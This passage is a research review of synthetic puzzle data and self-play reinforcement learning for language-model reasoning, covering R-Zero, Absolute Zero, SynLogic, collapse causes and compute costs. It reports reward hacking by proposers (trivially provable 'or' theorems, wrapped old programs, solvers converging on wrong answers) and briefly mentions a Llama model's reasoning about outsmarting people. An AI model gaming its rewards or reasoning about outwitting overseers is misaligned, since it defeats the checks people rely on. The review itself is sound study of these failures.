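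A larger experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base on 35,000 mathematics and 9,000 programming questions, with and without 17,000 puzzles, for the same number of steps. Adding the puzzles raised the model's score on BBEH from 18.5 to 28.6 and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 55.2 to 57.5. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 34.5 to 35.8, a difference of about three correct attempts out of 240. The puzzles made up more than a quarter of the training set and improved logic without visible harm to mathematics.

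### Remaking SynLogic's puzzles

With PuzzleClone, a person describes a puzzle in a small formal language, and software produces variations and solves them. The software must first reproduce the original puzzle and its known answer, as a test of the description. Xiong and colleagues described SynLogic's puzzles this way and generated 35,829 new ones. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them raised its score on MATH500 from 75.2 to 79.8 and on AIME 2024 from 13.3 to 23.3, a gain of three problems on AIME.

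Xiong and colleagues infer that their puzzles are at least as effective as the originals, because SynLogic-7B scored only 71.8 and 10.0 on the same tests. But SynLogic-7B started from the base model, which scored 64.6 on MATH500, so it gained 7.2 points there, compared with 4.6 for the model trained on the remade puzzles. Neither comparison shows which set is better, because the starting models had different room to improve. The result is better evidence that such puzzles can help a model that already follows instructions.

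### Generators written by models

Writing generators by hand takes skill and time, so some researchers have language models write them, though the code may then contain mistakes. *AutoLogi* (2025) had models such as GPT-4 write the checkers, and about 3% of the checking results were wrong.

For *ReSyn*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight puzzle-generating programs for each of about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring". One program generates puzzles about finding the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers. A model reviewed the code and the questions, and a statistical test removed any program whose puzzles didn't get harder as the difficulty setting rose. The remaining 418 programs produced 16,000 training puzzles. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 65.9 to 75.2 on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the easier predecessor of BBEH, and from 9.8 to 14.0 on AIME 2024. Some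 of the keywords came from showing a model sample problems from BBH, so BBH isn't far from the training tasks.

The researchers also varied where the correct answers came from. BBH accuracy was 75.2 when Claude wrote a checker, 74.9 when it wrote code to compute the answer, and 68.8 when it worked out the answer in words. Running code therefore seems to matter more than whether the code checks an answer or computes one. On BBEH, though, the three versions scored within half a point of each other.

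Using more programs also helped. With the total fixed at about 16,000 puzzles, 400 programs gave a BBH score of 75.2, 100 gave 69.9 and 25 gave 71.2. Since 25 programs did better than 100, it probably matters which programs are used as well as how many.

In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use model agents to turn existing puzzle generators into new ones. In one original puzzle, the solver gets the durations and deadlines of several activities and must work out how many a person can finish. The new version adds an earliest starting time for each activity, so the solver must sometimes decide whether to wait. Two rounds of this process produced 953 puzzle families from 400 hand-made ones.

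Each new puzzle family has to pass two main checks. First, three separately written solvers vote on the answer to a puzzle. Then five other agents, given only the puzzle's text, write code to solve it, and at least three must match the voted answer. In a sample of 100 attempts, 55 passed. An accepted family cost $1.18 on average, and checking took 88% of the budget.

Human reviewers checked 100 of the new families and judged 85 usable. In five of the others, the solvers disagreed with each other, which the vote can detect. In another five, the solvers agreed with each other but not with the puzzle's text. For example, the text might allow swaps in both directions while the code allowed only one. A fault like this can affect every puzzle the family produces.

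Liu, Wu and colleagues tested whether the new versions are better for training by applying the method to the 30 Enigmata families with adjustable difficulty. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 240 steps on either 8,776 original puzzles or 8,758 new ones. Training on the new puzzles gave higher scores on BBH (67.3 against 61.8) and AIME 2025 (16.4 against 11.5), but a slightly lower score on MATH500 (82.7 against 83.6). The average advantage over five mathematics tests was 1.6 points.

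Two training runs with the same number of puzzles and steps can still use different amounts of computation, because a model may write longer answers to some puzzles than to others. In the main experiment, which used the 400 original families, the model trained on new puzzles generated about 20% more tokens. About half of its advantage remained when Liu, Wu and colleagues compared the models at equal token counts. They report no such comparison for Enigmata.

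### How much mathematics improves

The gain in mathematics depends heavily on the starting model. In Liu, Wu and colleagues' main experiment, training on the new puzzles raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average on five mathematics tests from 17.1 to 28.4. For the version of Qwen3-8B that had already learned to reason at length, the average rose only from 68.1 to 69.8. Training on SPIRAL's games produced a similar difference. Since base models also gain from learning the answer format, the smaller gain better indicates what logic itself contributes.

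Wong and colleagues trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle, and its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.5 to 48.2. More than half of that increase came from one test, based on China's university entrance exam, where accuracy rose from 33.0% to 47.3%. On AIME 2024, the model solved two more of the 30 problems. Scores on the two largest benchmarks barely changed. MATH rose by 0.9 points, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell by 0.8. Training on only one kind of puzzle usually helped less, and training only on zebra puzzles, where the solver matches people to houses and nationalities, slightly lowered the average.

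The gains were largest on problems of medium to fairly high difficulty. Accuracy on the easiest and hardest problems stayed flat or fell slightly. Wong and colleagues argue that the step-by-step elimination puzzles teach is useful for the middle group, while easy problems need recall and the hardest need special tricks. They may be right, but almost any training that made a model more reliable could produce the same pattern. The model has little room to improve on problems it nearly always solves, and greater reliability won't help with problems it can't solve at all.

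The results from Reasoning Gym are larger but harder to interpret. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on algorithmic tasks raised its accuracy on the library's algebra tasks from 23.8% to 52.9%. Training on games raised algebra accuracy by 21.8 points, even though the model made little progress on the games. Some of this improvement could come from learning the answer format, which was also rewarded. A control run that rewarded only the format, like the one for Self-Questioning Language Models, would help separate the effect of learning the format from better reasoning.

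For their outside tests, Stojanovski and colleagues trained models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators, so the transfer was still from mathematics to mathematics. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, within the margin of error.

### When other puzzles displace mathematics

Adding puzzles to the training data can also coincide with lower mathematics scores. Liu, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on several mixtures of old AIME problems, their new logic puzzles and ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. The table gives the scores after 240 steps.

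| Training data | Share of mathematics | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problems | 100% | 26.5 | 15.2 |
| AIME problems and logic puzzles | 50% | 29.7 | 22.4 |
| AIME problems, logic puzzles and ARC-AGI | 18.5% | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 0% | 17.3 | 14.0 |

Replacing half the mathematics with logic puzzles raised both scores. The AIME problems came from 1983 to 2023, when the exam had fewer than 1,000 problems in total, so the 31,342 examples in the first mixture must repeat each problem more than 30 times. The puzzles therefore replaced repeated problems, and they might have helped less if they had replaced new ones.

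With ARC-AGI in the mixture, the scores fell almost to the level of training without any mathematics. Liu, Wu and colleagues blame the visual puzzles, which they think reward quick pattern matching instead of written steps. Consistent with this, the model's answers stayed shorter. But the share of mathematics also fell from 50% to 18.5%, which alone could have lowered the scores. A run with 18.5% mathematics and extra logic puzzles in place of ARC-AGI would separate the two explanations. SynLogic includes ARC-AGI as one of its 35 tasks, and the models trained on its mixtures kept up in mathematics.

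Skills don't always transfer within logic either. Zhu and colleagues tested their small model on four kinds of reasoning in a made-up world of people, objects and family relations. After reinforcement learning, the model's gains in deduction, rule-finding and analogy were 50% to 70% as large at difficulty levels outside the training data as at levels within it. Abduction, which means working backwards from a result to a missing event or fact, got worse at the levels outside the data. The finding may not hold for larger models, but it suggests that a generator should cover the kinds and levels of reasoning that the developer wants.

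### What a few hundred puzzles can do

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 100 to 500 generated problems about counting, graphs or positions on a grid. To sort the problems by difficulty, they had ten other models attempt them. The easy sets contained only problems that at least two-thirds of those models solved, while the mixed sets also included medium and hard ones. The table gives accuracy on new problems from the same generators.

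| Training set | Counting | Graphs | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| 100 easy | 21.9 | 33.3 | 49.9 |
| 100 mixed | 44.2 | 29.1 | 56.6 |
| 500 easy | 44.2 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| 500 mixed | 35.5 | 34.0 | 55.7 |

Training on 100 problems doubled accuracy on the spatial task. Bauer and colleagues base their figure of up to five times the sample efficiency on the counting task, where 100 mixed problems worked as well as 500 easy ones. The mixed problems didn't have this advantage on graphs, where the model often ran out of tokens on the harder problems before giving a usable answer.

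Bauer and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on every set within a task, so the model saw each problem in a smaller set more often. This may explain why training on 500 mixed counting problems gave worse results than training on 100, since accuracy during training was still rising when the run ended. They ran each configuration only once and didn't test the models on outside benchmarks.

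Liu, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on just 236 of their original puzzles for 240 steps, and its average on the five outside mathematics tests rose from 17.1 to 25.1. Training on all 5,718 original puzzles for the same number of steps gave 25.4. The number of puzzles made more difference with the new versions, where 236 gave 26.1 and the full set of 15,671 gave 28.4.

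## Why does self-play stall or collapse?

Most of the benefit of adversarial self-play comes early, even though the method should keep producing useful questions as the solver improves. R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's mathematics average from 42.58 to 48.06 in its first iteration. The second and third iterations together added about one point (48.44, then 49.07), and the fourth lowered the score to 46.52. Some self-play runs stall or slip back a little like this, while others collapse and the model loses abilities it had before training.

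### R-Zero's labels get worse as its questions get harder

In R-Zero, the most obvious possible cause is the vote that supplies the answers. The voted answers matched GPT-4o's 79% of the time in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder. A copy of the solver saved after the first iteration correctly answered 59% of the first iteration's questions but only 47% of the third's.

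A vote exaggerates changes in the solver's accuracy because it picks whichever answer is most common. Suppose the solver's ten attempts are divided between the right answer and one wrong answer. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the vote picks the right answer about 90% of the time, with ties broken at random. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right only about 27% of the time. Wrong answers usually vary more than this, which makes the vote more accurate, but it still exaggerates changes in the solver's accuracy.

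Huang and colleagues also ran R-Zero on two smaller models and checked all three models' labels against Gemini's answers. The table shows the label accuracy for each iteration, followed by the change in the average mathematics score.

| Iteration | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6%, +10.6 | 69.4%, +6.5 | 71.0%, +5.5 |
| 2 | 53.4%, −0.2 | 55.2%, 0.0 | 56.2%, +0.4 |
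| 3 | 50.8%, −2.1 | 52.2%, −2.2 | 48.8%, +0.6 |
| 4 | 44.0%, +0.1 | 45.2%, +1.2 | 42.2%, −2.6 |

All three models made nearly all their progress in the first iteration, when the labels were most accurate. Even so, Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. They note that the 0.6B model started to decline at a label accuracy of 70.6%, while the 4B model tolerated 48.8%. This comparison seems to use the wrong iteration for the 0.6B model. As they describe the question sets, 70.6% belongs to the iteration in which that model gained 10.6 points, and it declined only in the next one, at 53.4%. Their conclusion may still be right, because label accuracy doesn't determine the result by itself: the 1.7B model lost two points at 52.2% and then gained one at 45.2%.

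Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its own biases. Results from the version of R-Zero that used one model to both write and solve questions are consistent with this. Its score fell in every iteration after the first, ending at 43.89, barely above the untrained model's. By the third iteration, only 32.6% of its labels were correct.

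### Different wording, same problem

R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this penalty fell during training while two other measures of repetition rose. The proposer returned to questions from earlier iterations, which the penalty doesn't cover. It also wrote questions that looked different but required the same reasoning. For example, a question that asks how many chickens and rabbits a farmer has, given the number of heads and legs, shares few words with one about cars and wheels, but both can be solved with the same pair of equations.

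To detect this, R-Diverse uses a coding model to turn each question into a short Python solution with generic variable names, then compares the solutions. It also stores past questions, penalises new ones that resemble them, and mixes some old ones into the solver's training. With R-Diverse, Qwen3-4B-Base reached a mathematics average of 50.68 after three iterations and 52.59 after five, when R-Zero would already have been declining. R-Diverse still gets its answers from a vote, so the longer improvement suggests that repetition was part of R-Zero's problem. But more varied questions might also have produced better labels, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of repetition and label quality.

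In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Zero for five iterations, three times for each model size. Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.9 before training to 39.4 after it. The generated questions lost most of their variety between the first and second iterations, and standard measures of repeated wording did not detect the loss.

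Their remedy is to block a random part of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch so that it can't settle on fixed phrases. Blocking 25% raised the 8B model's final average to 43.8. On the 4B model, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5. This version of R-Zero takes its answers from the proposer instead of a vote, so the loop can stall even without a vote.

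Dineen and colleagues attribute stalling and collapse in self-play to the lack of rules like those of Go. The proposer can earn its reward by writing an ambiguous question or by reusing a trick that worked before.

### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, varied the rewards and the filter separately. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base writes short Python functions with inputs and predicts the outputs, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. The researchers changed three parts of the system.

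- **The proposer's reward** is one minus the solver's success rate. To measure success, the system compares the solver's answers with either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer claimed.
- **The solver's reward** is either 1 for matching the interpreter's output or, for each answer, the share of 16 attempts that gave it.
- **The data gate** is the filter that decides which tasks enter the training pool. When it is on, a program must run and give the same output twice. When it is off, any task in a readable format gets in.

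The researchers repeated the experiment in a small language they invented, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one answer, and the model can't have seen the language before. The table gives the final accuracy.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
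| Interpreter | Interpreter | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | Interpreter | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every run learned with the gate on, but without it every Python run fell far below the untrained model, and the models also got worse at predicting inputs and writing code. The choice of reward mattered much less. When the gate was on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did nearly as well as one rewarded for correct answers.

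As with R-Zero's vote, rewarding agreement can make a common wrong answer even more common. Eventually all 16 attempts give that answer and earn the full reward of 1. Their advantages are then zero, so the reward cannot correct the mistake. In the ungated Python runs, the solver reached this state within about 200 steps, earning an almost perfect reward while getting almost no answers correct.

Checking answers with the interpreter didn't prevent the ungated Python runs from failing either. The training pool filled with programs whose output can change between runs, for example because it depends on the order in which Python lists the members of a set. A sensible prediction can then be marked wrong because the program printed something else when the interpreter ran it. The small language has no such programs, and solvers trained on it with rewards from the interpreter stayed close to the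 untrained model's accuracy.

The test in the small language has only 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the improvements to about 0.6 are less certain. The gate needs an interpreter to execute each program, so even the training run whose rewards didn't use the interpreter depended on it. Mathematics problems in ordinary language have no equally simple check.

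Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the interpreter's correct outputs. They attribute this to the reward producing clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver can quickly reach a consensus. That explains why the collapse came sooner, but not why the consensus is wrong, since clean programs should also be the easiest to answer correctly. The effect may not be general, because in the small language the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

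### Letting a few bad tasks through

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failed tasks through the gate, basing the solver's reward on agreement and the proposer's reward on its own claims. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 when 20% got through and 0.004 when 40% did.

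A broader average that included other kinds of tests was slightly above its starting level even at 40%, so it didn't show the collapse. The reward alone would have made the training look successful.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. The model kept pace with a fully strict run until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Oddly, this did more harm than the same leak from the start. The damage may take a long time to appear, or results may vary a lot between runs, which repeated runs would show.

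*Rate or Fate?* predicts that learning on a fixed set of questions continues as long as the checker's two error rates add up to less than one. If the gate counts as the checker, the total at a 40% leak is only 0.4, yet the model collapsed. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to feedback, because bad tasks in the pool also influence what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose because *Rate or Fate?* deals with errors in marking answers, while the gate's errors were in admitting tasks. The solver's reward was also unreliable even for good tasks.

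Strict filtering prevented collapse but didn't keep the model learning. In the run that used the interpreter for both rewards, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps while the proposer was adding new tasks. It rose more slowly until step 440 as the solver reused old ones, then levelled off. By the end of the strict run without interpreter rewards, less than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the pool. Loosening the filter didn't bring in more useful tasks, so Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside.

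### Do the tasks run out of things to teach?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, focus on the supply of new material. They argue that a loop can keep producing tasks, including harder ones, without producing anything new for the model to learn. They measure this with epiplexity, a quantity from earlier work on information theory that estimates how much reusable structure a particular model can extract from a dataset.

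The calculation trains a model to predict the text of the tasks and adds up how much its predictions improve:

$$\sum_i \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(z_i)}\right)$$

$P_i(z_i)$ is the probability the model assigns token $z_i$ just before training on it, and $P_M(z_i)$ is the probability the fully trained model assigns it. If training raises a token's probability from 1/32 to 1/4, its log loss falls from five bits to two, so the token contributes three bits.

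A thousand copies of the identity function would score low because the model could predict them almost immediately. Random strings should also score low because they contain no pattern to learn. To limit the effect of memorisation, the value is taken from the training epoch with the best balance between the size of this sum and the error on held-out tasks.

Liu and colleagues first measured the epiplexity of tasks in Absolute Zero's format. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with higher epiplexity, and induction tasks scored much higher than deduction or abduction tasks. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with Absolute Zero's method for nine iterations. The solver's reward rose for all three types of task, from 0.15 to 0.94 in abduction, but epiplexity didn't rise steadily with it. They take this as evidence that a rising reward can hide the fact that the loop has stopped producing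 anything new.

For induction, though, epiplexity jumped oddly between about 76,000 bits in five of the nine iterations and 460,000 or more in the other four. It seems unlikely that the tasks repeatedly became six times richer and then poorer again. A small change in the data may instead have changed which training epoch gave the best balance, and the researchers took the value from that epoch. Liu and colleagues call the experiments diagnostic and note that the measure isn't yet widely validated. Dineen and colleagues applied it to R-Zero and found a simpler pattern, in which epiplexity and other measures of variety settled early.

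Pu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues agree that better rewards won't be enough and that the generated data needs attention, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Pu and colleagues worry about invalid tasks, and Liu and colleagues about tasks that may be valid but have little left to teach. The identity function has little to teach, but it would always pass Pu and colleagues' gate because it runs and gives the same output for a given input. The gate would rightly reject a long program whose output varies between runs, even though the program might have plenty of structure for a model to learn.

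The two explanations are compatible if invalid tasks cause collapse and repetitive ones cause a stall. Pu and colleagues' strict runs support this because they stayed stable but stopped improving when new tasks ran out. As remedies, Liu and colleagues suggest bringing in outside information, as document-based systems do, and letting the model grow or reason for longer as the tasks become richer. They also suggest feeding the solver's improvements back into the proposer and verifier.

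### Correct proofs of useless theorems

Proposers can exploit their rewards even when every answer is guaranteed to be correct. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. They started with 3,323 target theorems. For each one the solver hadn't proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier theorem. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored the new theorem for relevance and clarity, and the proposer's reward was this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty.

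When the researchers removed the Guide, the proposer eventually learned to write long statements joined by "or". These made up more than 80% of its output but less than 10% of the targets, and its conclusions were on average nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. Proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three, which may be why a statement could look complicated and still be provable. Without the Guide, the solver had more provable theorems to train on but proved fewer of the targets. From the training curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the share of targets proved would level off at 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it. This 1.6-point benefit is modest, since they treat differences below 1.1 points with caution.

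The version without the Guide still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, probably because the proposer's prompt included an unproved target each time it wrote a theorem. With the targets removed from the prompt as well, self-play gave no advantage.

The odd statements took over only after about four million proof attempts, so shorter experiments could easily miss this kind of failure. Some shortcuts appear sooner, such as when the Absolute Zero proposer wraps an old program in a new one. Zhao and colleagues also saw signs of collapse when they chose the proposer's examples mainly from recent tasks, so they chose them uniformly instead.

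### When the solver's answers become too similar

The proposer can also run out of reward because the solver has become too predictable. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem, the solver's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) fell quickly. The solver then proved a given theorem on nearly every attempt or on none. The proposer gets zero reward in both cases, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone. Their main system avoids this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proves at most half the time.

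Chae and colleagues found that entropy also falls in Absolute Zero. With the 3B model, entropy fell less when they stopped training the proposer, perhaps because training one model for both roles puts more pressure on it.

Chae and colleagues also used pass@k to test whether Absolute Zero teaches a model to solve new problems. On two programming benchmarks and AIME, the trained models beat the untrained ones when given a few attempts but fell behind when given many. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. The deficit with many attempts wasn't statistically significant, however, and other research has found a clearer one with ordinary RLVR. Chae and colleagues infer that Absolute Zero better preserves the range of problems the original model can solve, and suggest that the variety of self-generated questions may help.

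Self-play training left about 46% of the parameters in the 7B Absolute Zero model unchanged. Published models trained with ordinary RLVR had a larger share of unchanged parameters, and models trained by imitation had a smaller share. These models also differed in their data and amount of training, so self-play may not be the reason.

Chae and colleagues offer a proof that Absolute Zero can't go beyond its starting model. Training reinforces only answers that the model produces, so an answer with zero probability can never appear. The zero-probability case matters little in practice, because a language model gives almost every sequence some probability. For very unlikely answers, they show only that the probability can't grow by more than a fixed factor in each step. Even a limit of 10% growth per step would allow a 190-million-fold increase over 200 steps.

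Bailey and colleagues' results look more encouraging. Their system proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. That comparison is biased towards self-play, because it includes only targets that the other method had failed to prove, and a second ordinary run might have proved some of them too. But the estimated final share of targets proved was seven percentage points higher with self-play.

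### Worrying reasoning behind a valid task

Scores and validity checks also wouldn't reveal reasoning like the Llama model's text about outsmarting people. Python checks only the finished program, so a valid task can enter training regardless of what the model wrote while planning it. Zhao and colleagues saw several such passages, which they call the "uh-oh moment". Running the same prompt on the untrained Llama model would help show whether self-play contributed to them.

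### What would a fixed problem set avoid?

With a fixed synthetic set, no proposer trains alongside the solver, so no reward pushes the questions towards "or" statements or empty wrappers. If a vote supplies the answers before training, some will be wrong, but they won't change to match the solver's later mistakes. Developers can also inspect and repair the whole set before using it, and any error they miss won't influence later questions.

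A fixed set of questions doesn't prevent every failure. Synthesis pipelines also produce wrong answers and repetitive questions, and a solver can lose entropy in ordinary RLVR. The set becomes less useful as the solver improves.

In one experiment, Bailey and colleagues didn't train the proposer, much as Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof uses a fixed model to write problems. The supply of useful theorems shrank as the solver mastered the kinds that the proposer could write. The solver still did better than with reinforcement learning on the targets alone, but worse than with a trained proposer, even the one that drifted into "or" statements. A set written in advance would probably run out of useful theorems sooner, since the untrained proposer could keep writing new ones about unproved targets.

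This disadvantage may matter little in a short run. Solvers trained on DARC's fixed questions outscored those trained with R-Zero, whose adaptive proposer began writing repetitive questions after only an iteration or two. In a longer run, developers could write a new set whenever the solver has mastered most of the old one. The questions would partly keep up with the solver, and developers could check each set before training on it.

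## What does each approach consume when it is said to use little or no data?

Claims about "data" are a poor guide to what each approach consumes, which developers need to know when choosing between running a proposer and writing a fixed problem set. The Absolute Zero paper lists 484,000 examples for one rival model, 8,500 for another and 0 for Absolute Zero. These figures count the questions and answers a developer supplies for reinforcement learning. They exclude the tasks Absolute Zero writes for itself, its attempts at them, and everything the model learned beforehand.

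Yu and colleagues distinguish external data, which someone supplies, from internal data, which the model generates during training. External data includes questions and labels written by people, while internal data includes rollouts, which a developer can count as whole attempts or in tokens. Some resources fit neither category, such as calls to a teacher model, GPU hours, and the human work of writing prompts, generators and checkers. The number of questions is also ambiguous, because a system may write many more than it trains on.

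GPU hours would be the most useful common measure of computation, but the papers on Absolute Zero, R-Zero, PromptCoT 2.0 and SynLogic don't report them. Readers can still estimate the number of rollouts from the published settings.

### Absolute Zero: up to 960,000 outputs

Each training step in Absolute Zero uses 384 outputs, 64 for each of the six combinations of role and task type. Half are proposed tasks and half are attempts at tasks, so the full 500 steps use 96,000 of each.

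The solver also makes eight attempts at each valid new task to measure its difficulty, which could add another 768,000 attempts. That would bring the total to 960,000, with four-fifths used only to calculate the proposer's reward. The actual total is lower because the solver doesn't attempt invalid proposals. Ordinary GRPO doesn't need these extra attempts because the model trains on the same attempts that reveal a question's difficulty.

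People contribute only the seed program, the prompts and the validation code, and none of this grows with the number of tasks.

### R-Zero: 80,000 answers to filter 8,000 questions

Huang and colleagues give a "global batch size" of 128 for both roles in R-Zero but don't specify whether it counts prompts or rollouts. The calculation below, for one iteration, assumes it counts prompts.

| Stage | Questions written | Solver answers |
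|---|---|---|
| Training the proposer (5 steps, 4 questions per prompt, 10 answers each) | 2,560 | 25,600 |
| Building the training set (10 answers per candidate) | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Training the solver (15 steps, 5 attempts per question) | 0 | 9,600 |

The three iterations behind the main results therefore require about 377,000 outputs, counting both questions and answers. Only 8% of these are attempts used to train the solver. If the batch size counts rollouts instead, the two training stages produce fewer outputs and the filtering stage accounts for an even larger share.

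The 80,000 answers also supply the pseudo-labels, but many of them are probably wasted. The solver trains for 15 steps of 128 questions, so it can use at most 1,920 of the 8,000 candidates, and the system generates about 42 answers for every question it uses. If more than 24% of the candidates pass the filter, R-Zero could stop generating answers early and still have enough questions.

R-Zero uses even less human input than Absolute Zero, mainly a short prompt and the rules for voting, filtering and rewards. The prompt names several branches of mathematics, but this guidance doesn't seem essential. When Huang and colleagues let the proposer write questions on any subject, the 4B model's scores barely changed and the 8B model's rose slightly on average.

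### PromptCoT 2.0: how much of the training set is synthetic?

PromptCoT 2.0 uses annotations from four language models. Its training loop also samples eight rationales for each of its 15,586 seed problems, or about 125,000 per pass. Zhao and colleagues repeat these passes until the procedure converges, but they don't say how many they ran.

The reinforcement learning sets also contain many problems that PromptCoT 2.0 didn't generate. Most of the existing mathematics problems come from DeepScaleR, an open collection for reinforcement learning.

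| Problems | For the 4B model | For the 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic mathematics | 30,435 | 3,333 |
| Mathematics from DeepScaleR | 12,971 | 4,804 |
| Synthetic programming | 1,872 | 1,024 |
| Programming from contest sites | 2,835 | 2,048 |
| **Total** | **48,113** | **11,209** |
| **Synthetic share** | **67%** | **39%** |

Most of the 30B model's training problems (6,852) come from existing collections, and 4,357 are synthetic. Zhao and colleagues don't report a run on the existing problems alone, so it isn't clear how much of the model's improvement comes from the synthetic ones.

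A larger model answers each synthetic mathematics problem eight times, and a vote among those answers determines the label. This took about 243,000 answers from a 30B model for the 4B solver and about 27,000 from GPT-OSS-120B for the 30B solver. The solver still receives much less information from the larger model than it would through imitation, because it never sees the larger model's working.

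In addition, the solver made eight attempts per problem, or about 385,000 for the 4B model and about 90,000 for the 30B model. These counts would be higher if the totals in the table exclude problems that the difficulty filter removed.

Zhao and colleagues also say that PromptCoT 2.0 is more data-efficient than OpenMathReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning. They report that the 4B model did better with about 90% as many mathematics problems as the first and 10% as many programming problems as the second. But they had cut both rival sets to a comparable size, and PromptCoT 2.0's set is 90% mathematics and 10% programming. The reported percentages probably just describe this mix, which would mean that each model trained on about the same number of problems.

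Whether data is counted in examples or tokens also matters in the imitation experiments, where all the problems are synthetic. PromptCoT 2.0 has 4.77 million examples there, about four times the 1.2 million in OpenThoughts3. But its solutions average 7,351 tokens, compared with 18,740 in OpenThoughts3, so it has only about 1.6 times as much solution text.

### SynLogic: human work on programs

In SynLogic, people do most of their work before any puzzles are generated. Liu and colleagues wrote checkers for all 35 tasks and generators for 33 of them. They took the puzzles for the other two, zebra puzzles and ARC-AGI, from existing sources. Each task also needed difficulty settings and a template to turn the puzzle into words. They don't report how long this took, or how many calls to DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the chat models they needed to set the range of difficulty.

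The 33,000 puzzles for the 32B model come to about 940 per task. The same programs could produce many more with almost no extra effort, so the size of the set is a poor measure of the work that went into it. Training on the puzzles takes additional compute. At 16 attempts per puzzle, one pass through the set takes 528,000 rollouts, and rollouts averaged around 4,000 tokens by the end of training.

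### The costs side by side

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a run on a curated set that is suitable for comparison. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on 1,209 questions chosen at random from DeepScaleR, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts at each. Test scores improved little after about 1,000 steps, or about one million rollouts. By then the model had attempted each question about 850 times on average.

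The table counts whole runs, and the figures for R-Zero assume that a batch means 128 prompts.

| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, three iterations | PromptCoT 2.0, 30B model | SynLogic, 32B model | Curated run, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions | 0 | 0 | 15,586 seeds; 6,852 in the training set | Puzzles for two tasks; number not reported | 1,209 |
| Existing labels | 0 | 0 | Answers or tests for the 6,852 | Not reported | 1,209 |
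| Questions a model wrote | Up to 96,000 | 31,680 | 4,357 used; total not reported | 0 | 0 |
| Different questions the solver trained on | Up to 96,000 | Up to 5,760 | 11,209 | About 33,000 | 1,209 |
| Solver's training rollouts | 96,000 | 28,800 | About 90,000 | 528,000 per pass | 1,024,000 |
| Extra answers for scoring, filtering or labels | Up to 768,000 | Up to 316,800 | About 27,000 for labels; filtering not reported | Not reported | 0 |
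| Other models | None | None | Six, for annotations, tests and answers | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and chat models, to set difficulty | None |
| Main human work | Prompts and validation code | Prompt, voting and filtering rules | Annotation prompts | 33 generators, 35 checkers | Collecting questions and answers |

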